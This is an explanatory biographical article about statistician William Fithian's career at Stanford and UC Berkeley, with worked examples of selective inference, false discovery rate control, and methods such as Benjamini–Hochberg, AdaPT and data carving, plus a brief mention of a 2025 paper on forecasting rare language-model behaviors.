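# William Fithian: a statistician's career from Stanford to UC Berkeley, and the 2025 paper on forecasting rare AI behavior

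## Fithian's career in outline, and the statistics needed to follow it

William Fithian, who also publishes as Will Fithian, is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley (UC Berkeley). Fithian mainly studies how researchers can draw valid conclusions when they choose a question after seeing the data, and how they can limit false findings when they test many hypotheses at once. Fithian completed a PhD at Stanford University in 2015 and then joined the Berkeley faculty.

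Readers who follow AI safety may know Fithian from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., February 2025), which presents a method for predicting harmful behaviors too rare to turn up in a small test of a language model. Most of the ten authors worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Fithian was the only one from UC Berkeley. Developers test a model on a limited number of queries, but users may later send it billions. Inferring what a far larger sample will contain from a small one is a statistical problem, which partly explains why a statistician was among the authors.

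### Posts, teaching and meetings

Fithian moved to Berkeley within months of the PhD. AcademicJobs' *Rate My Professor Will Fithian*, a profile on a job-listings site, shows Fithian teaching there by the fall of 2015. UC Berkeley's *About the Program* and *Statistics*, the statistics entries in the university's guides for 2017–18 and 2022–23, both list Fithian as an assistant professor. AcademicJobs gives the rank as associate professor. The profile is undated but includes a course from the fall of 2025, so the promotion probably came between the 2022–23 academic year and about the end of 2025. Associate professor is therefore the most likely rank in late 2026, though a job site is weaker evidence than a university document. There is no sign of a move or an outside post. JSM's *William Fithian* (2025), from the August 2025 program of the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference,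 lists Fithian at Berkeley.

AcademicJobs also lists two teaching awards from Fithian's Stanford years, one from the statistics department in June 2012 and the university-wide Centennial Teaching Award in June 2015. Fithian's first course at Berkeley was Stat 212A, a graduate class on selective inference, which covers methods for drawing valid conclusions about questions chosen by looking at the data. Fithian has taught Stat 210A, Theoretical Statistics, most often, every fall from 2016 to 2021 and again in 2025. It is one of seven core courses, of which first-year PhD students normally take four. Fithian has also taught Data 8, an introduction to data science, and a seminar on statistical methods for mapping where species live.

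The student Raban wrote up 29 lectures by Fithian as *Statistics 210A Lecture Notes*. The lectures begin with the mathematical foundations of probability and go on to estimation, hypothesis testing and resampling methods. The last three cover testing many hypotheses together, which is also one of Fithian's research subjects.

Fithian was also an organizer, with Rina Foygel Barber and Daniel Yekutieli, of a workshop on the interface between selective inference and machine learning. Kuffner, a statistician at Washington University in St. Louis, listed it for March 9–13, 2020, at the Banff International Research Station in Canada. Fithian gave an invited talk at the 2025 Joint Statistical Meetings on estimating the rate of false discoveries when an analyst selects variables for a model.

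### Students and co-authors

Fithian has supervised at least two doctoral students jointly with senior Berkeley colleagues. Xiao Li finished in spring 2021, with Fithian and Bin Yu as co-chairs of the dissertation committee. In the acknowledgments to *Interpretable and efficient statistical approaches for biomedical data* (2021), Li credits Fithian with guiding Li's first research project at Berkeley, teaching Li to write technical papers and give talks, and helping Li find internships. Li adds that it sometimes took days to understand an argument Fithian had made in a meeting. Nguyen names Fithian and Michael Jordan as advisers, and posted a paper on false discoveries with Fithian in June 2025.

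Other people often named alongside Fithian are co-authors, who are not necessarily former students. Lihua Lei has written several papers with Fithian on multiple testing, and Lei's webinar slides, *AdaPT* (2021), list Fithian as a collaborator. Tijana Zrnic, another co-author, completed a Berkeley PhD in 2023 under Moritz Hardt and Michael Jordan, according to the Stanford profile *Tijana Zrnic*. AcademicJobs gives a longer list of co-authors, including Trevor Hastie and Jonathan Taylor from the Stanford years, Aaditya Ramdas, and Yoav Benjamini, one of the two statisticians who introduced the false discovery rate.

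### Null hypotheses, p-values and confidence intervals

Most of Fithian's papers start from a statistical test. A test begins with a null hypothesis, the default claim that there is no effect, such as that a drug does nothing or that a gene has no link to a disease. The analyst then asks how surprising the data would be if that claim were true.

Suppose a coin lands heads 65 times in 100 flips. The null hypothesis is that the chance of heads is one half. If that is true, the chance of a result at least this lopsided, meaning 65 or more heads or 65 or more tails, is about 0.0035. This is called the p-value. It is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. An analyst who works at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, and so accepts a 5% risk of rejecting it when it is true. The p-value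 is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common unfair coins are.

A confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown quantity, here the chance of heads. A 95% interval is calculated so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. For n flips of a coin with chance θ of heads, the share of heads has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, a formula Raban gives in the second lecture. Substituting the observed share, 0.65, for θ gives a standard deviation of about 0.048. Going 1.96 standard deviations to either side of 0.65 gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.74.

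One way to build a 95% interval is to include every value that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The coin's interval excludes 0.5, which agrees with the small p-value.

### Choosing the question after seeing the data

Both guarantees assume that the analyst fixed the question before looking at the data. Suppose a laboratory tests twenty drugs in independent trials, each at the 5% level, and none of the drugs works. Each trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty trials is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^20, or 64%. If the laboratory reports only the trial with the smallest p-value, as though it had run no others, it will announce a useless drug 64% of the time instead of 5%. The nominal 95% confidence interval for the selected drug will also miss the true effect, zero, 64% of the time, because it excludes zero exactly when the test rejects.

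This can happen without twenty formal tests. An analyst who glances at a chart, sees one pattern that stands out and tests only that pattern has already compared it by eye with many others, and it is hard to say how many. Fithian's Stanford dissertation, *Topics in adaptive inference* (2015), calls most inference procedures "formally invalid" after such "data snooping", but also observes that in most real problems it is hard to specify a reliable model in advance. Telling analysts never to look at their data first would therefore rule out much of what they do. Selective inference tries to let them look and still make valid claims afterward, by accounting for how they chose what to analyze. When they choose a statistical model, such as a set of variables to include in a regression, this is usually called post-selection inference.

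### Testing many hypotheses at once

In the drug example, the laboratory could also report all twenty trials and make each test stricter. The classical aim is to keep the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false rejection, at or below a chosen level α. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects only those of the m hypotheses with p-values of α/m or less. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an α/m chance of being rejected, and there are at most m of them, so the chance of any false rejection is at most α. This bound comes only from adding probabilities, so it holds however the tests depend on one another.

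Convention partly determines what counts as a family of tests. Raban reports the observation that a journal will require a correction from someone who submits ten experiments in one paper, but nobody objects if the same person sends the ten experiments to ten different journals.

Bonferroni's strictness makes real effects hard to detect when m is large. A geneticist who screens thousands of genes expects most of the null hypotheses to be true and plans to follow up on the promising genes, so a few false leads among several hundred may be acceptable. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a criterion for this situation. If a procedure rejects R null hypotheses and V of those rejections are false, the false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero when R is zero. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of this proportion, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole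 study. Benjamini and Hochberg published the idea in 1995. By Raban's account, they had proposed it in 1988 and needed seven years to find a journal that would take it.

The same paper gave a method for keeping the FDR below α, now known as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, or BH. It has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and so on up to the largest, which faces α itself.
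3. Find the last p-value in the sorted list that is at or below its threshold, and reject its null hypothesis along with all those before it.

If five hypotheses have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.2 and 0.6, and α is 10%, the Bonferroni threshold for each is 0.10/5 = 0.02.

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | BH rejects | Bonferroni rejects | Estimated false share with the cutoff here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
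| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | yes | yes | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.04 | yes | yes | 3% |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.06 | yes | no | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | no | no | 25% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | no | no | 60% |

BH rejects three null hypotheses and Bonferroni rejects two. Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni that also controls the familywise error rate, relaxes the threshold after each rejection, here from 0.10/5 to 0.10/4 to 0.10/3. It also rejects two, because the third-smallest p-value, 0.035, is just above the third threshold, 0.0333.

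The last column shows the reasoning behind BH. When a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the analyst rejects every hypothesis with a p-value at or below a cutoff t, the expected number of false rejections is therefore at most mt, which it reaches when all m null hypotheses are true. Dividing mt by the number of rejections gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. At a cutoff of 0.035, there are three rejections and at most 5 × 0.035 = 0.175 expected false ones, so the estimate is 5.8%. At 0.2, there are four rejections and at most one expected false one, so the estimate is 25%. BH chooses the largest cutoff at which the estimate is no more than 10%.

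BH rejects every hypothesis up to the last p-value under its threshold, so it can reject a hypothesis whose own p-value is above its threshold. If the second and third p-values in the example were 0.05 and 0.055, the second would be above its threshold of 0.04, but the third would be below its threshold of 0.06, so BH would reject all three hypotheses.

With five hypotheses the methods differ by one finding, but in large studies the difference is much bigger. Raban works out the case of 10,000 hypotheses and 100 rejections. To make the hundredth rejection, Holm's procedure needs the hundredth smallest p-value to be at most α/9,901, while for BH α/100 is enough.

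The 10% guarantee in the example applies to the long-run average share of false findings across studies, some with no false findings and others with many. It does not apply to these three findings in particular. Their false share could be zero, one third, two thirds or one, and the analyst does not know which.

A second limitation is that the result for one hypothesis depends on which others are tested with it. Suppose the fourth p-value were 0.09 instead of 0.2. Its threshold is 0.08, so BH does not reject it. But if we add five hypotheses whose nulls are obviously false, with p-values near zero, the 0.09 ranks ninth of ten, its threshold rises to 0.09, and BH rejects it. Raban's notes describe this as a way to cheat, which controlling the familywise error rate does not allow.

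The proof that BH keeps the FDR at or below α is short when the p-values are independent, and much of the later research on the FDR starts from it. Suppose one null hypothesis is true and all the other p-values are fixed. Let K be the number of rejections BH would make if this hypothesis had a p-value of zero. When BH rejects the hypothesis, lowering its p-value to zero doesn't change the number of rejections, so that number is already K. BH therefore rejects the hypothesis exactly when its p-value is at most αK/m. The chance of this is αK/m, because the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A false rejection among K rejections adds 1/K to the false discovery proportion, so the hypothesis contributes αK/m times 1/K on average, which is α/m. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, the FDR is α × m₀/m, which is never more than α. With three true null hypotheses out of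 five and α at 10%, the FDR would be 6%.

The step that gives the chance as αK/m requires independence because K depends on the other p-values. When p-values come from neighboring genes or overlapping sets of patients, the others may carry information about the one in question. If they do, that p-value is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 once the others are fixed, and the calculation fails.

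## Stanford, to 2015: smaller samples and tests that allow for selection

Trevor Hastie was the primary adviser for Fithian's dissertation, *Topics in adaptive inference*, and Emmanuel Candès, Jonathan Taylor and Robert Tibshirani also advised it. Its three main chapters concern methods that adapt to the data. Chapter 2 is essentially a paper with Hastie on shrinking a huge data set before analyzing it. Chapter 3 is essentially a paper with Dennis Sun and Taylor on valid inference after choosing a model. Chapter 4, unpublished at the time, applies selective inference to checking whether the candidate who leads a poll really leads in the population, and to drawing exact conclusions after the data have failed a test of the analyst's assumptions.

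### Keeping the surprising data points

The paper with Hastie is about logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a web page is spam. If p is the probability of a yes, the method models the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as a weighted sum of the page's features. Fitting the model to an enormous data set is slow, and many data points add little. For example, when there are a million negative examples for each positive one, most of the negatives are nearly redundant.

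Epidemiologists have long used case-control sampling, which typically keeps equal numbers of positives (cases) and negatives (controls) and adjusts the model's constant term. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, show that this can mislead when the model is wrong. In their invented example, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model that leaves out this interaction gives oatmeal an odds ratio of about 4.0 when fitted to the whole population, but 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls. Oatmeal then looks protective because the sampling gives more weight to people whose risk was negligible.

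Their alternative has four steps:

1. Fit a rough "pilot" model, or reuse an old one, such as yesterday's.
2. Keep each data point with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. This is |y − p̃|, where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and p̃ is the pilot's predicted probability of a positive.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the points kept.
4. Add the pilot's coefficients to the new ones.

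Suppose the pilot correctly assigns each of 10,000 points a 1% probability of being positive, and 100 of them are positive. The method keeps 99% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, or about 99 of each. Among the points kept, positives and negatives are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero. Adding the pilot's log-odds, about −4.6, restores the original probability of 1%. If the pilot is somewhat wrong, the second fit estimates its error and the last step corrects it.

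Fithian and Hastie proved that the final estimate has exactly twice the large-sample variance of an estimate from the full data, however small the subsample is. The result assumes that the logistic model is correct, and that the pilot is independent of the data and converges to the truth as its own sample grows. Doubling the variance makes confidence intervals about 41% wider. Multiplying the acceptance probabilities by five, and giving extra weight to points whose multiplied probability exceeds 1, cuts the added variance from 100% to 20% of the full-data variance. When the data are very unbalanced, this subsample has roughly three times as many points.

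They also tested the method on 350,000 web pages, about 60% of them spam. The two classes were fairly balanced, but most pages were easy to classify, so the method kept only about 10% of the data. The variances increased by slightly more than the predicted factor of two, compared with a factor of about five for ordinary case-control sampling. The pilot in this test reused some of the same data, so the result did not depend on strict independence. Fithian and Hastie could not guarantee that any particular pilot sample would be large enough. *Surprise sampling* (2020) later extended the method.

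### Borrowing from a second data set

Fithian and Hastie also worked on mapping where species live. Many records show where people found a species but not where they looked and found none. In 2013 they compared the main statistical models for such records. In 2015, with the ecologists Jane Elith and David Keith, they combined these plentiful but biased records with smaller planned surveys and pooled data from many species to estimate the bias.

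*Semiparametric exponential families for heavy-tailed data* (Fithian and Wager, 2013) uses a second data set to help estimate the tail of a distribution, meaning its extreme values. The paper's example is an internet company that tries a new page layout on some of its users. If the top 0.1% of users bring in 10% of revenue, even a large trial contains few of these top users. The company can use its data on millions of users outside the trial as the second data set.

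Their method reweights users outside the trial who spend more than a threshold so that they resemble the trial's big spenders. A user whose spending exceeds the threshold by x gets a weight proportional to exp(ηx/(κ + x)). The method estimates η from both samples, while κ sets the scale. The fraction x/(κ + x) never exceeds 1, so a single enormous value cannot dominate the estimate. Fithian and Wager derived this form from extreme value theory, which describes the tails of distributions, assuming that the two groups' tails thin out at the same rate.

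They tested the method on Facebook advertising data by repeatedly drawing 200,000 users from one layout and 3 million from another. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the typical error in predicted revenue was $54 million with a threshold at the 75th percentile, compared with $89 million for a standard method that caps extreme values. With an automatic rule for choosing the threshold, the error works out to about $83 million, so most of the gain depended on a good threshold. Of the Stanford papers, this one is closest to the 2025 work on rare AI behavior, which also estimates a tail from limited data.

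### Valid answers to selected questions

Sun and Taylor joined Fithian on the dissertation's most influential topic. They first circulated their paper in 2014 and later revised it. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, propose that a test should control its selective error. This is the probability that the test rejects a true null hypothesis, given that the analyst selected that hypothesis and the model behind it:

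P(reject H₀ | the analyst selected M and H₀) ≤ α

Here M is the model, H₀ is the null hypothesis and α is the permitted error rate, usually 5%. They sum up the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

Suppose scientists measure 1,000 effects, all of them truly zero, and each measurement follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They test only the results above 1 or below −1, about 317 of them. The usual 5% test rejects when a result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens for about 50 of the 1,000. All 50 are among the 317, so the error rate among the hypotheses tested is 50/317, or 16%. Bringing it back to 5% requires a cutoff of 2.41, which leaves only about 16 false rejections.

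Selective error is the rate of mistakes among the true null hypotheses tested, while the false discovery rate is the rate of mistakes among the reported findings. In this example the selective error is 5%, but all 16 remaining rejections are false, so the share of false findings is 100%.

One advantage is that research groups do not need to coordinate. If every group controls its own selective error at 5%, the whole field wrongly rejects at most 5% of the true null hypotheses it tests in the long run. The familywise error rate is not controlled across the field, because each group controls it only within its own experiments.

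### Why some models allow optimal tests

To control selective error, the analyst treats the data as if they arrived in two stages. The analyst first learns only that the data led to this question, and then learns the exact values. Only the information from the second stage counts as evidence. For example, the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, can select any of up to 2^p models from p variables. Each model corresponds to a region of possible data sets. The test measures how surprising the observed data are compared with other data sets in the same region.

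This is especially convenient for exponential families, a class of models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. With one unknown parameter θ, their probabilities have the form

f(y) = exp{θT(y) − ψ(θ)} f₀(y)

where T(y) is a summary containing everything the data reveal about θ, f₀ is a fixed baseline, and ψ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Conditioning on selection sets the probability of every data set outside the region to zero and rescales the rest. Only f₀ and ψ change, so the result is another exponential family with the same θ and T. A theorem that Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé published in 1955 therefore still applies. It gives the most powerful test among unbiased ones, meaning those that reject a false null hypothesis at least as often as they are allowed to reject a true one.

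The same theory handles other unknown quantities by holding their summaries fixed. Suppose a trial compares several heart drugs with a placebo, and the analyst tests only the drug with the lowest rate of heart attacks. The analyst holds fixed the results for the other drugs and the total number of heart attacks in the selected drug's group and the placebo group combined. Only the split of that total between the two groups remains uncertain. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for two-by-two tables, handles this problem. Selection adds the constraint that the drug's count must be low enough for it to have been chosen.

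These guarantees hold only if the selected model is correct, and a stronger assumption can change the result greatly. In one example, an analyst has two independent measurements, 2.9 and 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and tests whether the larger reflects a real effect. If the analyst assumes the other effect is zero, the p-value is 0.007. If the analyst leaves the other effect unknown and holds its measurement fixed at 2.5, the p-value is 0.30, because 2.9 is not surprising for a value that had to exceed 2.5.

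### Data carving

A simpler way to control selective error is data splitting, in which the analyst chooses a hypothesis using one part of the data and tests it on the rest. This is valid when the parts are independent, but it discards the information left in the first part after selection. Fithian and colleagues recommended data carving, in which the analyst chooses the hypothesis the same way but tests it on all the data, conditional on the selection. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, another valid test is never less powerful than a data-splitting test and is more powerful in some cases.

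Suppose an analyst takes two independent measurements of the same quantity and computes a confidence interval for it only if the first exceeds 3. Splitting uses only the second measurement, while carving also uses the information that selection leaves in the first. If the true value is far above 3, the first measurement was almost certain to pass, so selection uses up almost none of its information. Carving then has nearly two measurements, and the splitting interval is about 41% longer than carving's. If the true value is far below 3, selection leaves little information in the first measurement, and carving gains almost nothing over splitting.

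Fithian and colleagues also simulated data with 100 observations and 200 variables, seven of which had real effects. They used the lasso to select variables. In the table, power is the chance of detecting a real effect when the lasso has selected all seven.

| Observations used for selection | Test | Chance of selecting all seven | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Splitting | 9% | 93% |
| 50 | Carving | 9% | 99% |
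| 75 | Splitting | 68% | 47% |
| 75 | Carving | 68% | 97% |
| 100 | Conditional test on all the data | 99% | 80% |

With 75 observations used for selection, carving has twice the power of splitting. Using all 100 for selection gives the best chance of finding the right variables but lowers the power to 80%. Holding back two observations raises the power to 91%, an increase Fithian and colleagues could not explain.

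### The objection about wide intervals

The main practical objection is that conditional confidence intervals can be very wide. Suppose an analyst reports a measurement only if it exceeds 3. The conditional interval is almost the same as the usual one when the measurement is far above 3, but when it is barely above 3, the interval is wide and centered well below the measurement. Given that the measurement exceeded 3, true values of −10 and −11 would both put it just above 3, so the analyst can hardly distinguish them from the data.

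Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, worked out exactly when conditional intervals after the lasso have infinite expected length. In their simulations, a condition that guarantees infinite expected length usually held, except in somewhat extreme cases, such as when the lasso excluded almost every variable. A small share of enormous intervals can make the average infinite even if most intervals are short.

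Berk, Brown, Buja and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, instead widen the intervals enough to cover simultaneously every coefficient in every model the analyst could have chosen. The guarantee then holds however the analyst chose, even by informal browsing. But the number of test statistics grows quickly with the number of variables, p. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives it as p × 2^(p−1), which is 5,120 for ten variables and over 10 million for twenty. No general formula gives the necessary widening, so analysts approximate it by simulation, as *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) explains.

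Fithian and colleagues reply that a guarantee on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate on particular questions. Suppose researchers ask about red meat 90% of the time, with a 2% error rate, and about statins 10% of the time, with a 30% error rate. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, which meets the 5% target, but readers interested in statins get unreliable answers. Fithian and colleagues accept averaging error rates across large sets of interchangeable hypotheses, such as genes in a screening study.

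Neufeld, Perry and Witten give a similar example in *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the field. They simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly best, and built Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the apparent winner's true value. The intervals contained that value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate won. They therefore prefer conditional guarantees, though they concede that these can leave almost no power, and that an overall guarantee may then be more realistic.

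They also describe a remedy for the wide intervals, which is to add a little random noise to the data before selecting and then use the original data for inference. The intervals become much shorter, and selection gets only slightly worse. This may help explain why holding back two observations helped so much in the 2014 simulation. In simulations with regression trees, which divide data into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, noisy selection gave shorter intervals than data splitting for the same quality of selection.

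As of 2026, Neufeld and colleagues find that no approach is best in every case. Data carving uses more information than splitting, but it often needs difficult calculations for each selection method, and there is little ready-made software for it. Splitting works with standard software and allows informal exploration, but it cannot help when there is only one measurement per candidate. Fithian has since also worked on overall guarantees, including locally simultaneous inference with Tijana Zrnic.

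## Berkeley, from 2015: limiting false discoveries

BH uses only the p-values. A geneticist often knows more, for example which genes responded strongly in an earlier experiment, and would like to give the promising genes a looser threshold. But an analyst who raises the thresholds wherever the p-values turn out to be small will collect false findings. Much of Fithian's work at Berkeley is about overcoming such limits of BH while still controlling the false discovery rate.

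### Using side information

Lei and Fithian circulated their method, adaptive p-value thresholding or AdaPT, in 2016 and published it in 2018. The analyst may adjust the thresholds while looking at the data, but part of the data stays hidden:

1. The analyst gives each hypothesis a threshold s, which may depend on its side information. A typical starting value is 0.45 for all of them.
2. For p-values at or below s, or at or above 1 − s, the analyst sees only the pair p and 1 − p. A p-value of 0.01 therefore looks the same as one of 0.99. The p-values in between are fully visible.
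3. The analyst learns how many p-values are at or below their thresholds (R) and how many are in the mirror-image region near 1 (A), and estimates the false share among the R small ones as (1 + A)/R.
4. If the estimate is at most α, the analyst rejects those R hypotheses and stops. Otherwise the analyst lowers some thresholds, which reveals more p-values, and repeats step 3.

When a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is as likely to be near 0.99 as near 0.01, whereas real effects seldom produce p-values close to 1. The number of large p-values therefore indicates how many of the small ones are false findings. With 40 small p-values and 3 correspondingly large ones, the estimated share of false findings is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%, so an analyst with a 10% target can stop and report 40 findings. With 4 large ones, the estimate would be 12.5%, and the analyst would have to continue.

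The extra 1 in the formula is needed for the proof. Let V be the number of true null hypotheses with small p-values and U the number with mirrored ones. The false share is V/R, which equals (1 + U)/R times V/(1 + U). The first factor is at most α when the analyst stops, because U is no larger than A. For the second factor, each hidden p-value from a true null is like a fair coin that lands on "small" or "large". With n such coins, V/(1 + U) averages 1 − (1/2)^n, which is below 1. Lei and Fithian proved that the average stays at or below 1 even though the analyst decides when to stop. A drawback of the extra 1 is that the estimate can never be less than 1/R, so at a 10% target AdaPT reports at least ten findings or none.

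The guarantee holds however the analyst chooses the thresholds, whether by hunch or with a machine-learning model. A bad model makes AdaPT miss real effects but does not raise the false discovery rate above α.

In one test, Lei and Fithian searched 22,283 genes in breast cancer cells for those that respond to a low dose of estrogen. The side information was a ranking of the genes by their response to a higher dose. Earlier methods that used such a ranking had found hundreds of genes where BH found none. AdaPT found more than any of twelve competing methods at every target from 1% to 30%, and most of its findings were among the top 5,000 genes in the ranking. To check that AdaPT was not just fitting noise, Lei and Fithian shuffled the ranking 100 times, and the number of findings dropped sharply. Side information helped less on a set of 2,666 yeast proteins, where AdaPT did about as well as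 two simpler methods that ignore it.

The proof requires the p-values of true null hypotheses to be independent of one another and of all the other p-values. This is a serious restriction in genetics, because if a random disturbance lowers the p-values of several neighboring genes together, AdaPT can treat them as a real pattern.

### When the tests depend on one another

BH has a similar but milder difficulty. In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it still controls the false discovery rate under a certain kind of positive dependence. That condition fails for many ordinary problems, including two-sided tests on correlated normal measurements. Their correction for arbitrary dependence is to run BH at α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 1,000 tests the divisor is about 7.5, so a 5% target becomes 0.67%. For the five p-values in the opening section the divisor is 2.28. The third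 p-value is 0.035, and its threshold falls from 0.06 to 0.026, so that finding is lost.

Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, observe that most researchers, rather than accept this loss, use uncorrected BH and "hope for the best." Their alternative starts from the proof for BH, in which each true null hypothesis contributes α/m to the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. With 1,000 tests, the worst possible dependence can multiply a contribution by 7.5, and the general correction guards against that worst case for every hypothesis. An analyst who knows how the tests are correlated can calculate the contributions instead.

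Suppose one test uses a normal measurement Z₁, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if its null hypothesis is true. A second measurement, Z₂, also has standard deviation 1, and its correlation with Z₁ is 0.5. The quantity Z₂ − 0.5Z₁ is then independent of Z₁. If the analyst observes Z₁ = 2 and Z₂ = 1.8, this quantity equals 0.8. With it fixed at 0.8, Z₂ would have been 1.3 if Z₁ had been 1, and the analyst can find Z₂ for any other value of Z₁ in the same way. The analyst can then recalculate the whole study's results for each possible Z₁, count the rejections BH would make, and average over Z₁'s bell curve.

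Conditional calibration does this for each hypothesis:

1. Choose the loosest cutoff that keeps the hypothesis's average contribution at or below α/m. The cutoff applies to its q-value, the smallest α at which BH would reject it.
2. Reject every hypothesis whose q-value meets its own cutoff.
3. Step 1 relies on a provisional estimate of how many rejections there will be. If the actual number is too small, discard some rejections at random.

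Fithian and Lei proved that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α × m₀/m, the same bound that BH has under independence. They were uneasy about the third step because it could throw out a hypothesis with an extremely small p-value. The step hardly matters in practice, since some versions never need it and they never used it in their main simulations, which ran each setting 1,000 times.

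Those simulations included 1,000 correlated tests, ten of them with real effects just strong enough for BH to detect about 30%. Calibrating BH raised its power slightly. Calibrating the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, then recalibrating with a better estimate of the number of rejections, raised its power to about BH's. The results were also close to BH's on data linking HIV mutations to resistance to 16 drugs. The main benefit of calibration is therefore a proof of false discovery control, which BH lacks, with little or no loss of findings, rather than many new discoveries. The analyst must know at least part of the dependence between tests.

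Sometimes the analyst knows only which tests are independent. For example, genes on different chromosomes may be independent, while those on the same chromosome depend on one another in some unknown way. Fithian and Lei mentioned this case in 2020 and left it for future work. Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, represent it as a graph, with a line between any two tests that may be dependent. Their basic method, IndBH, takes each group of tests with no lines between them, sets all other p-values to 1 and runs BH. It rejects every hypothesis that BH rejects in at least one of these runs. IndBH is the same as BH when the graph has no lines, and the same as the Bonferroni correction when every pair of tests has a line.

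In the earlier example of five p-values, with α at 10%, if the third test may depend on the second but not on the first, one run includes the first and third together. Their p-values, 0.001 and 0.035, are below the thresholds of 0.02 and 0.04, so BH rejects both, and IndBH keeps all three of BH's findings. If the third test may depend on both of the others, no run combines it with either of them. Its p-value of 0.035 would then have to be below 0.02, so IndBH drops it.

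A refined version recovers some of the findings that IndBH loses. Nguyen and Fithian applied both to about 140,000 genetic variants from a study of schizophrenia, connecting two variants in the graph if they are on the same chromosome and people tend to inherit them together. The refined version kept most of BH's findings. Listing all the groups in a large graph could take impractically long, but the method can skip every hypothesis that BH would not reject. In a simulation with a million hypotheses, of which 1% had real effects, IndBH took about a second.

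The methods lose more power when real effects cluster among dependent tests, because evidence from one test cannot help reject its neighbors. An unnecessary line in the graph only reduces power, but a missing line can invalidate the guarantee. Nguyen's website lists the paper as under major revision at the *Annals of Statistics*.

### The weakest finding on the list

BH's guarantee concerns the average quality of a list of findings, so a few very strong findings can make up for weak ones near the cutoff. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) repeated the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper and found settings where BH kept the false discovery rate at 5% but the last finding, the one with the largest p-value, was false more than 30% of the time. A laboratory that pays for a follow-up experiment on each finding would do better to leave that one out.

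Their remedy, the support line procedure, gives each possible list a score. For the k smallest p-values out of m, the score is ℓk/m minus the largest p-value on the list, where ℓ is the acceptable chance that the last finding is false. The procedure chooses the list with the highest score. The five p-values give these scores:

| Findings kept | Largest p-value kept | Score with ℓ = 10% | Score with ℓ = 20% |
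|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.012 | **0.028** | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.025 | **0.085** |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

At 10%, the procedure keeps two findings. BH keeps three, because it takes the longest list whose score is not negative. Adding the third finding raises the cutoff from 0.012 to 0.035. If all five null hypotheses were true, an average of about 5 × 0.023 = 0.115 more p-values would fall below the cutoff, while the list gains only one finding. That suggests a chance of up to 11.5% that the third finding is false, which is above the 10% limit, so the procedure leaves it out.

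The support line procedure is not always stricter in practice. Suppose a false finding does nine times as much harm as a true one does good. The harm and good then cancel out in a list where 10% of the findings are false, so an analyst would want a false discovery rate well below 10%, but could accept any individual finding with less than a 10% chance of being false. An analyst content with BH at 10% must be willing to accept individual findings with a higher risk, perhaps 20% or 30%. With ℓ at 20%, the support line procedure also keeps three of the five.

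If the p-values are independent, and those of true null hypotheses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the last finding is false is exactly ℓ × m₀/m, because each of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a chance of ℓ/m of being the last finding. As with BH, this is an average over many studies. Soloff and colleagues give an example with a 20% target and 1,000 tests in which the risk at the cutoff stays below about 24% in 95% of studies. With 64,000 tests, the bound falls to 21%.

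The local false discovery rate is the chance that a particular finding is false, given its own p-value or test statistic. Bradley Efron and colleagues introduced the idea in 2001 using a Bayesian model, in which chance determines whether each null hypothesis is true. Many scientists object to this model because a drug either works or does not. In *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025), Xiang, Soloff and Fithian define the rate without prior probabilities. Among all the test statistics in a study expected to fall near a given value, it is the share that comes from true null hypotheses.

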